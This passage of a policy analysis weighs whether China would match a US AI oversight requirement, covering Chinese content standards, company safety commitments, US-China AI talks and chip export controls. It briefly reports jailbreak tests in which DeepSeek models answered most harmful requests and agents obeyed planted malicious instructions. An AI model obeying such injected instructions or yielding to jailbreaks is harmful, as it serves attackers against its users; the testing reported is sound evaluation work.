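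The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. Companies still have a strong reason to follow it because it is meant to support the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it, so the thresholds are probably ones that leading developers expected to meet. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

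### Why filters alone are not enough

Both documents limit how far a company can comply by training its model as usual and then filtering the answers. They define model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, so a filter should not help an answer count towards the 90 percent. Companies must also make the safety of generated content one of the main measures of quality during training. The 2025 standard suggests doing this by training the model on examples that people have annotated for safety.

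Companies also need filters, because a model that barely passes still gives an unacceptable answer to one in ten test questions. The 2025 standard requires companies to use tools such as keyword lists and classifiers to screen what users type.

DeepSeek-R1 is an example of developers changing the model itself. Perplexity had to post-train the published weights before they would answer questions on censored subjects, which would have been unnecessary if DeepSeek had only put filters around its own chatbot. Because DeepSeek published the restricted weights worldwide, a Chinese content rule also affected users abroad.

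### What compliance appears to cost

The data checks probably need little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, while running a model takes about two. A classifier with 1 percent as many parameters as the main model would therefore use about 0.3 percent of the training run's compute to read all the training data once. If the company discards two-thirds of what the classifier reads, the classifier must read three times as much data as the company keeps, and the figure rises to about 1 percent. At g = 5, losing 1 percent of compute causes a delay of about two days, compared with 0.8 months for the 10 percent share in the example requirement.

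Manual checks are also a small burden for a large developer. The minimum samples for a text model total 5,600 items. At five minutes each, one person could review them in about 12 weeks, and a team of 12 in about a week. These estimates exclude safety training, annotation and repeated tests after important updates, which could be a larger burden. The 2025 standard requires a reviewer to approve every piece of data annotated for safety.

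Lost data could matter more than compute. If 6 percent of a website's content is illegal or "unhealthy", a company is not allowed to collect any data from the site, even if software could remove that 6 percent. TC260 also bars companies from training on information that the authorities have blocked under cybersecurity law. These restrictions could reduce a model's knowledge, especially of foreign sources, although a developer that assesses its own data has some room to interpret them leniently.

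By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to Global Neighbours' *How China Could Keep Up With the Global AI Race*. A year later, Graylin and Rosenwasser counted more than 700 large models. The counts may not cover exactly the same things, but they suggest that filings rose from about 18 a month to more than 30. Neither count shows how many applications failed or how long companies waited.

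Regulation could account for at most about five months of delay in the public release of Ernie Bot, an early chatbot from Baidu. Baidu offered it by invitation in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, two weeks after the Measures took effect. Much of that delay came before the final rules existed, and Baidu may have needed some of the time to improve the product.

No measurement isolates the rules' effect on capability. A good test would compare the same model with and without the required data restrictions and safety training, on tasks unrelated to politics. Still, the rules did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, while the Measures were in force. But the gap in scores is a poor guide to how many months ahead American developers are, and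 Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the rules.

### Political control as the reason for the rules

China's experience shows that a government in a technology race may still place burdens on training. But Chinese leaders had a strong domestic reason to accept these burdens, because chatbots threatened the Communist Party's control over information. The Party benefits from censoring chatbots whatever other countries do. Protection against a loss of control over AI would depend partly on foreign developers, so Beijing might be less willing to accept burdens for that purpose if other countries did not.

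The tests reflect this priority. At least 400 of the 2,000 risk questions must concern socialist values, and no category covers models that deceive their developers or escape their control. TC260 tells companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no pass mark for these dangers, so testing for them is largely voluntary.

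The filing system could still support a broader oversight requirement. Regulators already receive safety reports before public launch, and they can ask companies to explain their training data and algorithms. They could add tests of whether a model deceives or helps with weapons without building a new system.

It would be harder to extend the system to training that never leads to a public product. To make such training meet the example requirement's 10 percent share, Beijing would have to apply the duty from the start of a large training run and remove the exemption for research.

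## Judging whether Chinese developers and the Chinese government would match the cost

The example requirement, unlike China's content rules, is meant to reduce the chance that a model escapes human control or helps someone cause mass casualties. Chinese developers may already pay for work to reduce these risks. If they don't, they might start once American developers did, or the Chinese government might require them to.

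### What Chinese developers do now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company was to set a limit on the risk it would accept, and to stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. Four more companies joined later. Eleven of the 20 are American and three are Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. In December 2025, METR listed 12 companies that had published such a framework, none of them Chinese.

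Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, and study frontier risks. They did not promise to publish a risk limit or to stop if they reached it.

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Published in July 2025, it covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Its yellow line marks an early warning of a risk, and its red line an unacceptable one. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models, none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical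 risks. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can test for these dangers, but it does not bind the companies that train China's best models.

Outside experts grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using published documents and each company's answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai scored slightly higher than Meta, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The institute has acknowledged that its measures favour companies that publish a lot, which is less common in China, and that Chinese companies rely less on voluntary rules because binding ones already apply to them.

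Other researchers have tested the models directly with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests. That September, CAISI tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several American models. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

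| Measure | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories with a published framework, December 2025 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 11 |
| Safety index grades, December 2025 | D− to D | D to C+ |
| Harmful requests answered, Cisco test | 100 percent (DeepSeek-R1) | 26 to 96 percent |
| Malicious requests answered, CAISI test | 94 percent (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 8 percent |

The 96 percent in the Cisco test is for Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. In a later Cisco test of eight open-weight models, longer conversations got past the safeguards of a French model most often (93 percent) and a small Google model least often (26 percent), with the three Chinese models in between. Weak safeguards therefore partly reflect how little some open-weight developers invest in them, wherever they are based. All these results are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the safeguards on Kimi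 K3 or GLM-5.3.

American and Chinese developers also differ in how their models are tested before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government testers examine some models before release. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing presented in 2025 as a counterpart to those testing bodies, began as a network of existing institutions with no duty to test new models. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not publish the results.

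Leading American developers therefore do more visible safety work than Chinese ones, though the difference is much smaller for Meta and xAI. None of these measures covers the share of compute a company uses for oversight. OpenAI's figure of about 20 percent extra for monitoring has no published Chinese equivalent.

### Would Chinese developers follow American ones?

Chinese companies made their industry commitments seven months after the Seoul summit, which suggests that American and European practice can spread to China when it requires little of companies. Oversight methods may also get cheaper for developers that adopt them later. If American developers published a working auditor model and its test environments, a Chinese developer could copy them instead of paying for years of research, much as it copies methods that improve capability.

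Even with copying, a developer still has to use a tenth of its compute to run the checks, and the slower its compute grows, the longer it takes to make up for that share. By the formula used earlier, the delay is 0.8 months when compute grows fivefold a year, 1.2 months when it triples and 1.8 months when it doubles. Adding the 60-day wait gives totals of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.8 months. Export controls that slow the growth of Chinese compute therefore also lengthen the delay from matching an American rule.

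Developers that publish their weights have another reason to limit spending on oversight. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with further training, so money spent on refusals mainly protects users of the developer's own service. Oversight that keeps a model from becoming deceptive would be more useful, but customers cannot easily see it and are unlikely to pay for it. Without a legal requirement, most Chinese developers would probably copy cheap tests and published methods but not divert compute to oversight or accept delays.

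### What Beijing has said about severe risks

China's top leaders have discussed AI safety for several years. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. But the session was mainly about self-reliance, and Xi also called for progress on advanced chips.

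The AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, goes into more detail. Version 2.0 warns that people could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI systems might escape human control. The framework is guidance, with no penalties and no required share of compute.

Some American analysts doubt that these passages drive policy. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China has so far treated model safety mainly as regime security. They cite a government think tank's safety benchmark that includes a category for "sensitive politics". The numerical standards for public chatbots, which set pass marks for political content but none for deception or weapons, support their reading.

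Internationally, China has also proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a capacity-building plan in 2024, and an action plan and a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Wong and Fedasiuk consider these proposals partly an attempt to win influence in developing countries and make Chinese models easier to export. The proposals emphasise access to AI and a larger role for the United Nations, so a government could support all of them without slowing any training runs.

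The Chinese government has acknowledged the dangers of AI in writing but has not yet required its developers to do much to reduce them. The US government's review of new models is voluntary, so there is little in American practice for China to match.

### The US–China dialogue

The Chinese and US governments held a single official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

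Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Neither mentions a duty on developers.

The channel depends on information that governments do not yet reliably receive. Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Li Qi and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, note that no US federal law explicitly requires such reports and that bills to require them have stalled in Congress.

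The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange is the part of the dialogue closest to the 60-day wait. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, proposed going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Chan thought a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

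Chinese state media have described a similar agenda. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected three topics: a shared definition of major risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. The account belongs to China's state broadcaster and cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It wanted the reporting rules to cover deadlines and the consequences of failing to report, which goes beyond the September agreement.

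Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement resembles a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

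Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders want regulations. In Shenzhen, however, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect US-China competition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips and remote access three days before the meeting, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

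United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again within the framework for trade talks. That framework puts senior leaders in charge of the dialogue, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The agreements so far show that both governments want to avoid accidents and misread attacks. They are weak evidence that either would accept slower development, since none of them limits a developer's compute or delays its work.

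### How Chinese officials and state media answered calls for pacing

When Amodei called in September for pacing, China's Foreign Ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. The *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published harsher reactions. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese commentators argue that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said American companies were nervous about Chinese progress.

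These commentators had reason to connect pacing with containment, because Amodei had tied pacing to the American lead and to tighter chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to make China wait while American developers kept their advantage.

The same newspaper also published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which argues that the two countries share AI's risks and warns that winning the race would not remove them. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that concern about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. He objected to using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages", but that objection does not rule out rules that apply equally to both countries.

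State media publish what the Party wants readers to hear, so they reveal little about how officials would respond to a costly American rule. They were also reacting to a proposal that combined pacing with chip controls. A rule that applied equally to Chinese and American models might draw a different reaction, although Beijing would have less reason to trust it while chip controls were tightening.

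### Would Beijing match American restraint or exploit it?

The case for expecting China to match American safeguards starts with risks that Beijing cannot avoid by winning the AI race. Abiri argues that capabilities spread between the countries within months, so a government that drops its safeguards to get ahead soon faces rivals with the same dangerous tools. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Beijing would benefit from preventing its own citizens from misusing a model, whatever Washington did. But Chinese safeguards would not protect China if Americans lost control of a system, so Chinese restraint against that danger would be more worthwhile if the United States had a credible rule.

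China may exploit an American delay instead of matching it, because it trails by a few months and has fewer chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. An American delay would make catching up easier. According to Kumari, Amodei himself thinks the incentive to break a broad agreement on slowing development could be enormous. He considers narrower agreements more realistic, such as bans on particular uses or tests for acute dangers, if the parties can verify them or if cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

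China's past behaviour fits the second case better, since Beijing tightened its control of technology companies when they seemed to have caught up and loosened it when they were behind. If that pattern continued, Beijing would use an American delay to catch up and might then regulate more strictly. The evidence is thin because it comes from one cycle of tightening and loosening and mostly concerns political control and market power.

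Beijing could also match only part of the requirement. Starting from a seven-month lead, and leaving aside what Chinese developers learn from American models, the example requirement would have these effects:

| Chinese response | Delay to Chinese models | Remaining American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No new requirement | None | 4.2 months |
| 30 days of misuse tests | 1.0 month | 5.2 months |
| 60-day wait only | 2.0 months | 6.2 months |
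| A requirement that causes the same delay | 2.8 months | 7.0 months |

Misuse tests are the most likely of these responses, because they serve Beijing's interests and would fit into the existing filing system. Diverting compute is the least likely, because it delays China more than it delays the United States and a foreign government would struggle to verify it. A legislator should therefore plan for a remaining lead of 4.2 months and treat any matching action by China as a gain.

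### Signs that would distinguish the two

Some evidence fits both predictions equally well. A government that meant to exploit an American delay would still join a dialogue and say that people must control AI, since neither requires it to give up much. Actions that require Beijing to give something up are more informative.

| What to watch | If Beijing is matching | If Beijing is exploiting the delay |
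|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | Pass marks for help with weapons and for deception | Pass marks only for content |
| Research exemption | Duties begin with large training runs | Models used internally stay exempt |
| Release dates | Longer gaps between Chinese models while outsiders test them | Gaps stay the same or shrink as American ones grow |
| Use of chips | No new push for speed | The state gathers chips from several companies into one project |
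| Open weights | Developers withhold weights when a model fails misuse tests | Developers publish them anyway |
| Incident channel | Prompt reports about Chinese models | Reports only about foreign ones |

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing intends to match the requirement. If a government that intends to match it is four times as likely to adopt binding pass marks for weapons tests as one that intends to exploit it, seeing Beijing adopt them should raise the estimate to 50 percent. A speech that both kinds of government are equally likely to give should leave the estimate at 20 percent.

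Several of these signs have other explanations. Safeguards against distillation contributed to Z.ai's delay in November, for example, so a longer gap between models does not prove that developers are testing them. Chinese companies may also stop publishing weights to sell access. A developer would provide more convincing evidence by publishing a failed test, giving it as the reason for a delay and releasing the model after fixing the problem.

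Chinese regulators may also take a long time to match an American rule, even if they want to. The numerical requirements for chatbots took 21 months to go from a technical document to a national standard. If the example requirement added a constant delay, American models would still be 2.8 months late after 21 months. If it slowed progress by a tenth, they would be about 4.1 months late, slightly more than the lead at the low end of the planning range.

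## Using chips and cloud access to bind foreign developers

If Beijing does not adopt an oversight requirement, the United States could still pressure Chinese developers through the chips they need. It could refuse to supply chips or computing time, which would slow developers but leave them free to train their models however they like. Or it could supply only developers that meet an oversight requirement. For example, a developer in Shanghai could rent American chips if it used 10 percent of its training compute for oversight and waited 60 days before releasing a model.

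No American chip rule in late 2026 appears to make access to chips depend on how a developer supervises its models. The rules depend on who the customer is, how powerful the chips are, where they will go and how well the data centre protects them.

### Chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the restrictions a year later, and exporters have since also needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024, BIS extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. It confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip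 License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Two other measures came closer to conditional access. In October 2024, the bureau created an authorisation for trusted foreign data centres, which could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that the data centres had to meet high physical security and cybersecurity standards in return. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there.

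The second was the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. It also offered the best chips and models to buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. When the Trump administration repealed the rule in November 2026, it also ended the data centre authorisation, removing the two programmes the government could most easily have extended to cover oversight.

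In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would give the government more information about how people use American chips. It would require American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

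The other proposal is location verification. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track their location and use. One method measures how long a signal takes to make the round trip between a chip and a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help detect smuggling, but a chip's location does not show whether a developer is supervising the model it trains there.

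| Instrument | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | In force, with later additions |
| Identity checks, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American cloud providers | Proposed |
| Data centre authorisation, October 2024 | Chips for foreign data centres with approved security | Repealed |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chips worldwide and the weights of some models | Never enforced, then repealed |
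| H200 policy, January 2026 | Some less advanced chips for China | Case-by-case licences |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | In force |
| Location verification | Where exported chips are | Proposed |

### Selling H200 chips to China

In January 2026, the United States made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, an exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and its shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the number of units it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of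 the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users.

These conditions protect American supply and help keep the chips away from prohibited users. A developer that meets them can still train a model without any oversight.

Few of the H200 sales may have happened. 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chips, in order to protect China's own chip industry. An offer to sell chips on certain conditions could therefore fail even if the developer wanted to accept it, because the Chinese government could block the purchase.

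### Renting chips in Asia

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. According to 80,000 Hours, renting is Chinese developers' biggest source of American compute, and most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. The bureau's earlier advice exempting such rentals dated from 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

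The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended that exemption on 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take almost 11 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is far below what frontier training requires. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a run between them.

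The rule can also apply when a company from another country rents the chips but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip suppliers must therefore find out who a data centre's customers are training models for, but they do not have to ask how the models are trained.

The tightening seems to have affected Chinese developers quickly. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report linking Zhipu AI's delays to reduced chip access, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres had spare capacity as a result. The new rule can explain only part of this, because it gave data centres that already served Chinese companies until February 2027 to obtain a licence. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told data centre operators earlier in November that companies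 from outside China must account for 51 percent of their business. Operators may also have cut back in anticipation of the rule.

The rule is also open to the legal challenge mentioned earlier. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law. If a court struck down the rule, the government would lose its most direct way to attach conditions to rented compute.

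### The supply chain behind American leverage

The United States can set terms for foreign buyers because few companies can make the best AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Making the most advanced chips also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export restrictions prevent it from selling them to China. The high-bandwidth memory these chips use comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American company.

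American law covers much of this chain. National Law Review notes that the November rule kept the advanced computing "foreign direct product rule", which applies to certain chips made abroad with American technology. These chips remain under American control even after a foreign company builds them into a server.

China's chip industry is weakest in lithography and memory. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without ASML's best machines. He estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

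Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could stay about the same despite this drop if Nvidia doubled its own. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and both the company and Chhabra, its head of national security, argue for strict controls. But the memory figures are consistent with the analysis.

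China can more easily find substitutes for tasks that don't need the best chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. So the United States should keep considerable leverage for at least another year.

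### How export policy changes the compute ratio

The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different export policies. Astral Codex Ten reports three of its results. The table converts each ratio into months with the same formula as before, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

| Export policy | American to Chinese additions | Equivalent lead |
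|---|---|---|
| No sales of advanced chips and no smuggling | 31 to 1 | 26 months |
| No sales, smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 to 1 | 17 months |
| The US allows sales of a chip under discussion in 2025 | About 2 to 1 | 5 months |

These ratios cover only new compute, whereas most of the current ratios given earlier cover each country's total compute. The conversion overstates the lead, as it did for those earlier ratios.

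The comparison between policies is more useful than the totals. Reducing the American compute advantage from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1 is equivalent to losing a year of compute growth, while diverting 10 percent of American compute to oversight is equivalent to losing 0.8 months. A legislator who wants to protect the lead should worry much more about chip sales than about the compute share of the example requirement. The difference would remain large even if the formula overstated both effects several times over.

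None of the three policies matches what happened in 2026. The US government allowed sales of the H200, which is less powerful than the chip in IFP's third scenario, and capped the amount. Beijing discouraged purchases, smuggling continued, and Chinese companies rented chips in other countries.

Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That is far below IFP's estimate of 31 to 1, perhaps partly because the study counts existing chips as well as new ones.

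### When a developer would accept a condition

Suppose the United States offers a Chinese developer compute on condition that it meets the example requirement. The developer's decision depends on four quantities:

- **V**, the value of the access compared with the developer's best alternative.
- **C**, the cost of meeting the requirement.
- **q**, the chance that the United States cuts off access later even though the developer complies.
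- **K**, the loss from being cut off, including unfinished training runs and the work of moving to other chips.

The developer should accept if V > C + qK.

All of these can be expressed in months of progress. If the developer's compute triples each year, the example requirement sets it back 3.1 months, including the 60-day wait. The table shows how large a risk of cut-off the developer could accept if a cut-off would set it back 10 months.

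| Share of the developer's compute that depends on the offer | Value of access | Highest acceptable risk of cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.4 months | None, because compliance costs more |
| 33 percent | 4.4 months | 13 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.6 months | 45 percent |

If there were no risk of being cut off, the developer would accept an offer that covered more than about a quarter of its compute. A small offer to a large developer would fail, and so would a generous offer if the developer expected the next president to withdraw it.

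The effect on the American lead depends on whether the Chinese developer already has the compute. The next table shows the effect if half of that developer's compute is at stake, starting from the 4.2-month lead that American developers still have after meeting the example requirement.

| American policy | Effect on the Chinese developer's models | Remaining American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 4.2 months |
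| Offers new compute with the condition | 4.5 months sooner | −0.3 months |
| Attaches the condition to compute it already rents | 3.1 months later | 7.3 months |
| Ends its access to that compute | 7.6 months later | 11.8 months |

A foreign developer that wants faster progress will accept new compute with conditions attached only if the compute speeds it up more than compliance slows it down. An offer of new chips therefore shortens the American lead whenever the developer accepts it. Adding conditions to existing access lengthens the lead, because the developer has to comply but gets no additional compute.

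Denying Chinese developers chips and cloud access would best protect the US lead, but their models would remain outside the oversight requirement. It would also leave the United States with less access to withdraw later. Conditional access is more useful to a government that cares as much about the safety of Chinese models as about staying ahead of them.

The government could try this through the licences required by the November rule. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have to apply for permission to continue, and the bureau reviews their applications case by case. The bureau could make approval conditional on the data centre's Chinese customers meeting the oversight requirement. The government would probably have to defend such a condition on national security grounds, since protecting national security is the main purpose of export controls.

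### What a cloud provider could verify

A government has more control over foreign developers when they rent computing power through the cloud than when they buy chips. A cloud provider can stop serving a developer that breaks a promise, but a developer that bought chips would still have them. The provider also sees some of what its customer does.

A cloud provider can measure the size of a training run from its own billing records. At 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Training also keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas answering users' questions involves many small, separate jobs. The provider could therefore recognise a large run without reading the customer's code.

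Checking the 10 percent share is harder, because an oversight job can look like any other computation from the outside. The developer would have to label its oversight jobs, which should add up to about 6.9 million chip-hours in this example. An auditor could then choose some at random, read their code and rerun them. If a fifth of the jobs were falsely labelled, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the false ones 99 percent of the time. The auditor would still need to recognise a false label and judge whether the genuine jobs did anything useful.

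| What to verify | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the customer | Ownership records | Cloud provider and chip supplier |
| Size of the training run | Chip-hours and network traffic | Cloud provider |
| Share spent on oversight | Labelled jobs, code and logs | Independent auditor |
| 60-day wait | Digital fingerprint of the finished weights and the release date | Regulator |
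| Further training elsewhere | Control over copies of the weights | Cloud provider, before any copy leaves |

The last item is the weakest point, because a developer could copy a partly trained model to China and finish it on Huawei chips, where the American provider could not see the training. To prevent this, the provider could keep the weights in its data centre until the auditor had approved the training and the 60 days were over. The developer could still remove safeguards afterwards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

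The cloud provider should not be the only one checking its customers, because it earns money from those it would have to report. The H200 policy offers a model for independence, since the laboratories that test the chips cannot have a financial interest in any party to the sale.

Existing customer checks could support the first two steps. Under the November rule, suppliers are expected to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that refusing to provide enough information is a warning sign. But a Chinese developer would be far more reluctant to show an American auditor its training code than its ownership records. An auditor from a third country might be more acceptable to both sides.

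### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls argue that cutting China off encourages it to build its own chips, which would eventually end American leverage. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that China is putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a single state fund, and worries that relying too heavily on restrictions will encourage alternative supply chains. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is consistent with this concern.

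China seems likely to pursue its own chips whether or not American ones are available. Its main chip programmes began years before the 2022 export controls, as Anthropic points out. The stronger evidence is that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 chip even after the United States had allowed them.

Controls probably add some urgency to China's effort to replace American chips, but the output and memory figures suggest that it will need years to do so. Astral Codex Ten expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Conditional access would therefore work best if the government tried it soon. Conditions could also push China harder to replace American chips, especially if Beijing saw American audits as a form of control over its companies.

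### Free sales and changing rules

A developer has little reason to accept a condition if it can buy similar chips without one. Suppose the American offer would double its compute, but buying H200s on ordinary terms would raise it by 60 percent. The developer would then gain only 2.4 months more from the conditional offer than from the unconditional chips, less than the 3.1 months it would lose by complying. To make the condition work, the government would have to apply it to sales as well as rentals.

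Frequent policy changes also make the offer less attractive. The United States loosened its rules on chip sales in January 2026 and tightened its rules on chip rentals in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that some chip rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable.

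A Chinese developer that had relied on the earlier advice would now expect a greater risk of being cut off. The United States could reduce this risk by issuing licences that last several years and stating in advance what would end them, but it would have to give up some freedom to use chips in trade negotiations.

Smuggled chips come without conditions, so enforcement matters too. Astral Codex Ten puts the bureau's annual budget for chip controls at about $50 million, which experts consider too little to stop smuggling. A larger budget would make it more effective both to deny access and to grant it with conditions.

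### Countries that host the data centres

Chip conditions also affect countries that have no dispute with the United States. Allied governments and the chip industry protested the diffusion rule before the Trump administration abandoned it. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The rule has also caused difficulties for chip designers in Israel, a close American partner, because companies based there cannot qualify for one of its exemptions.

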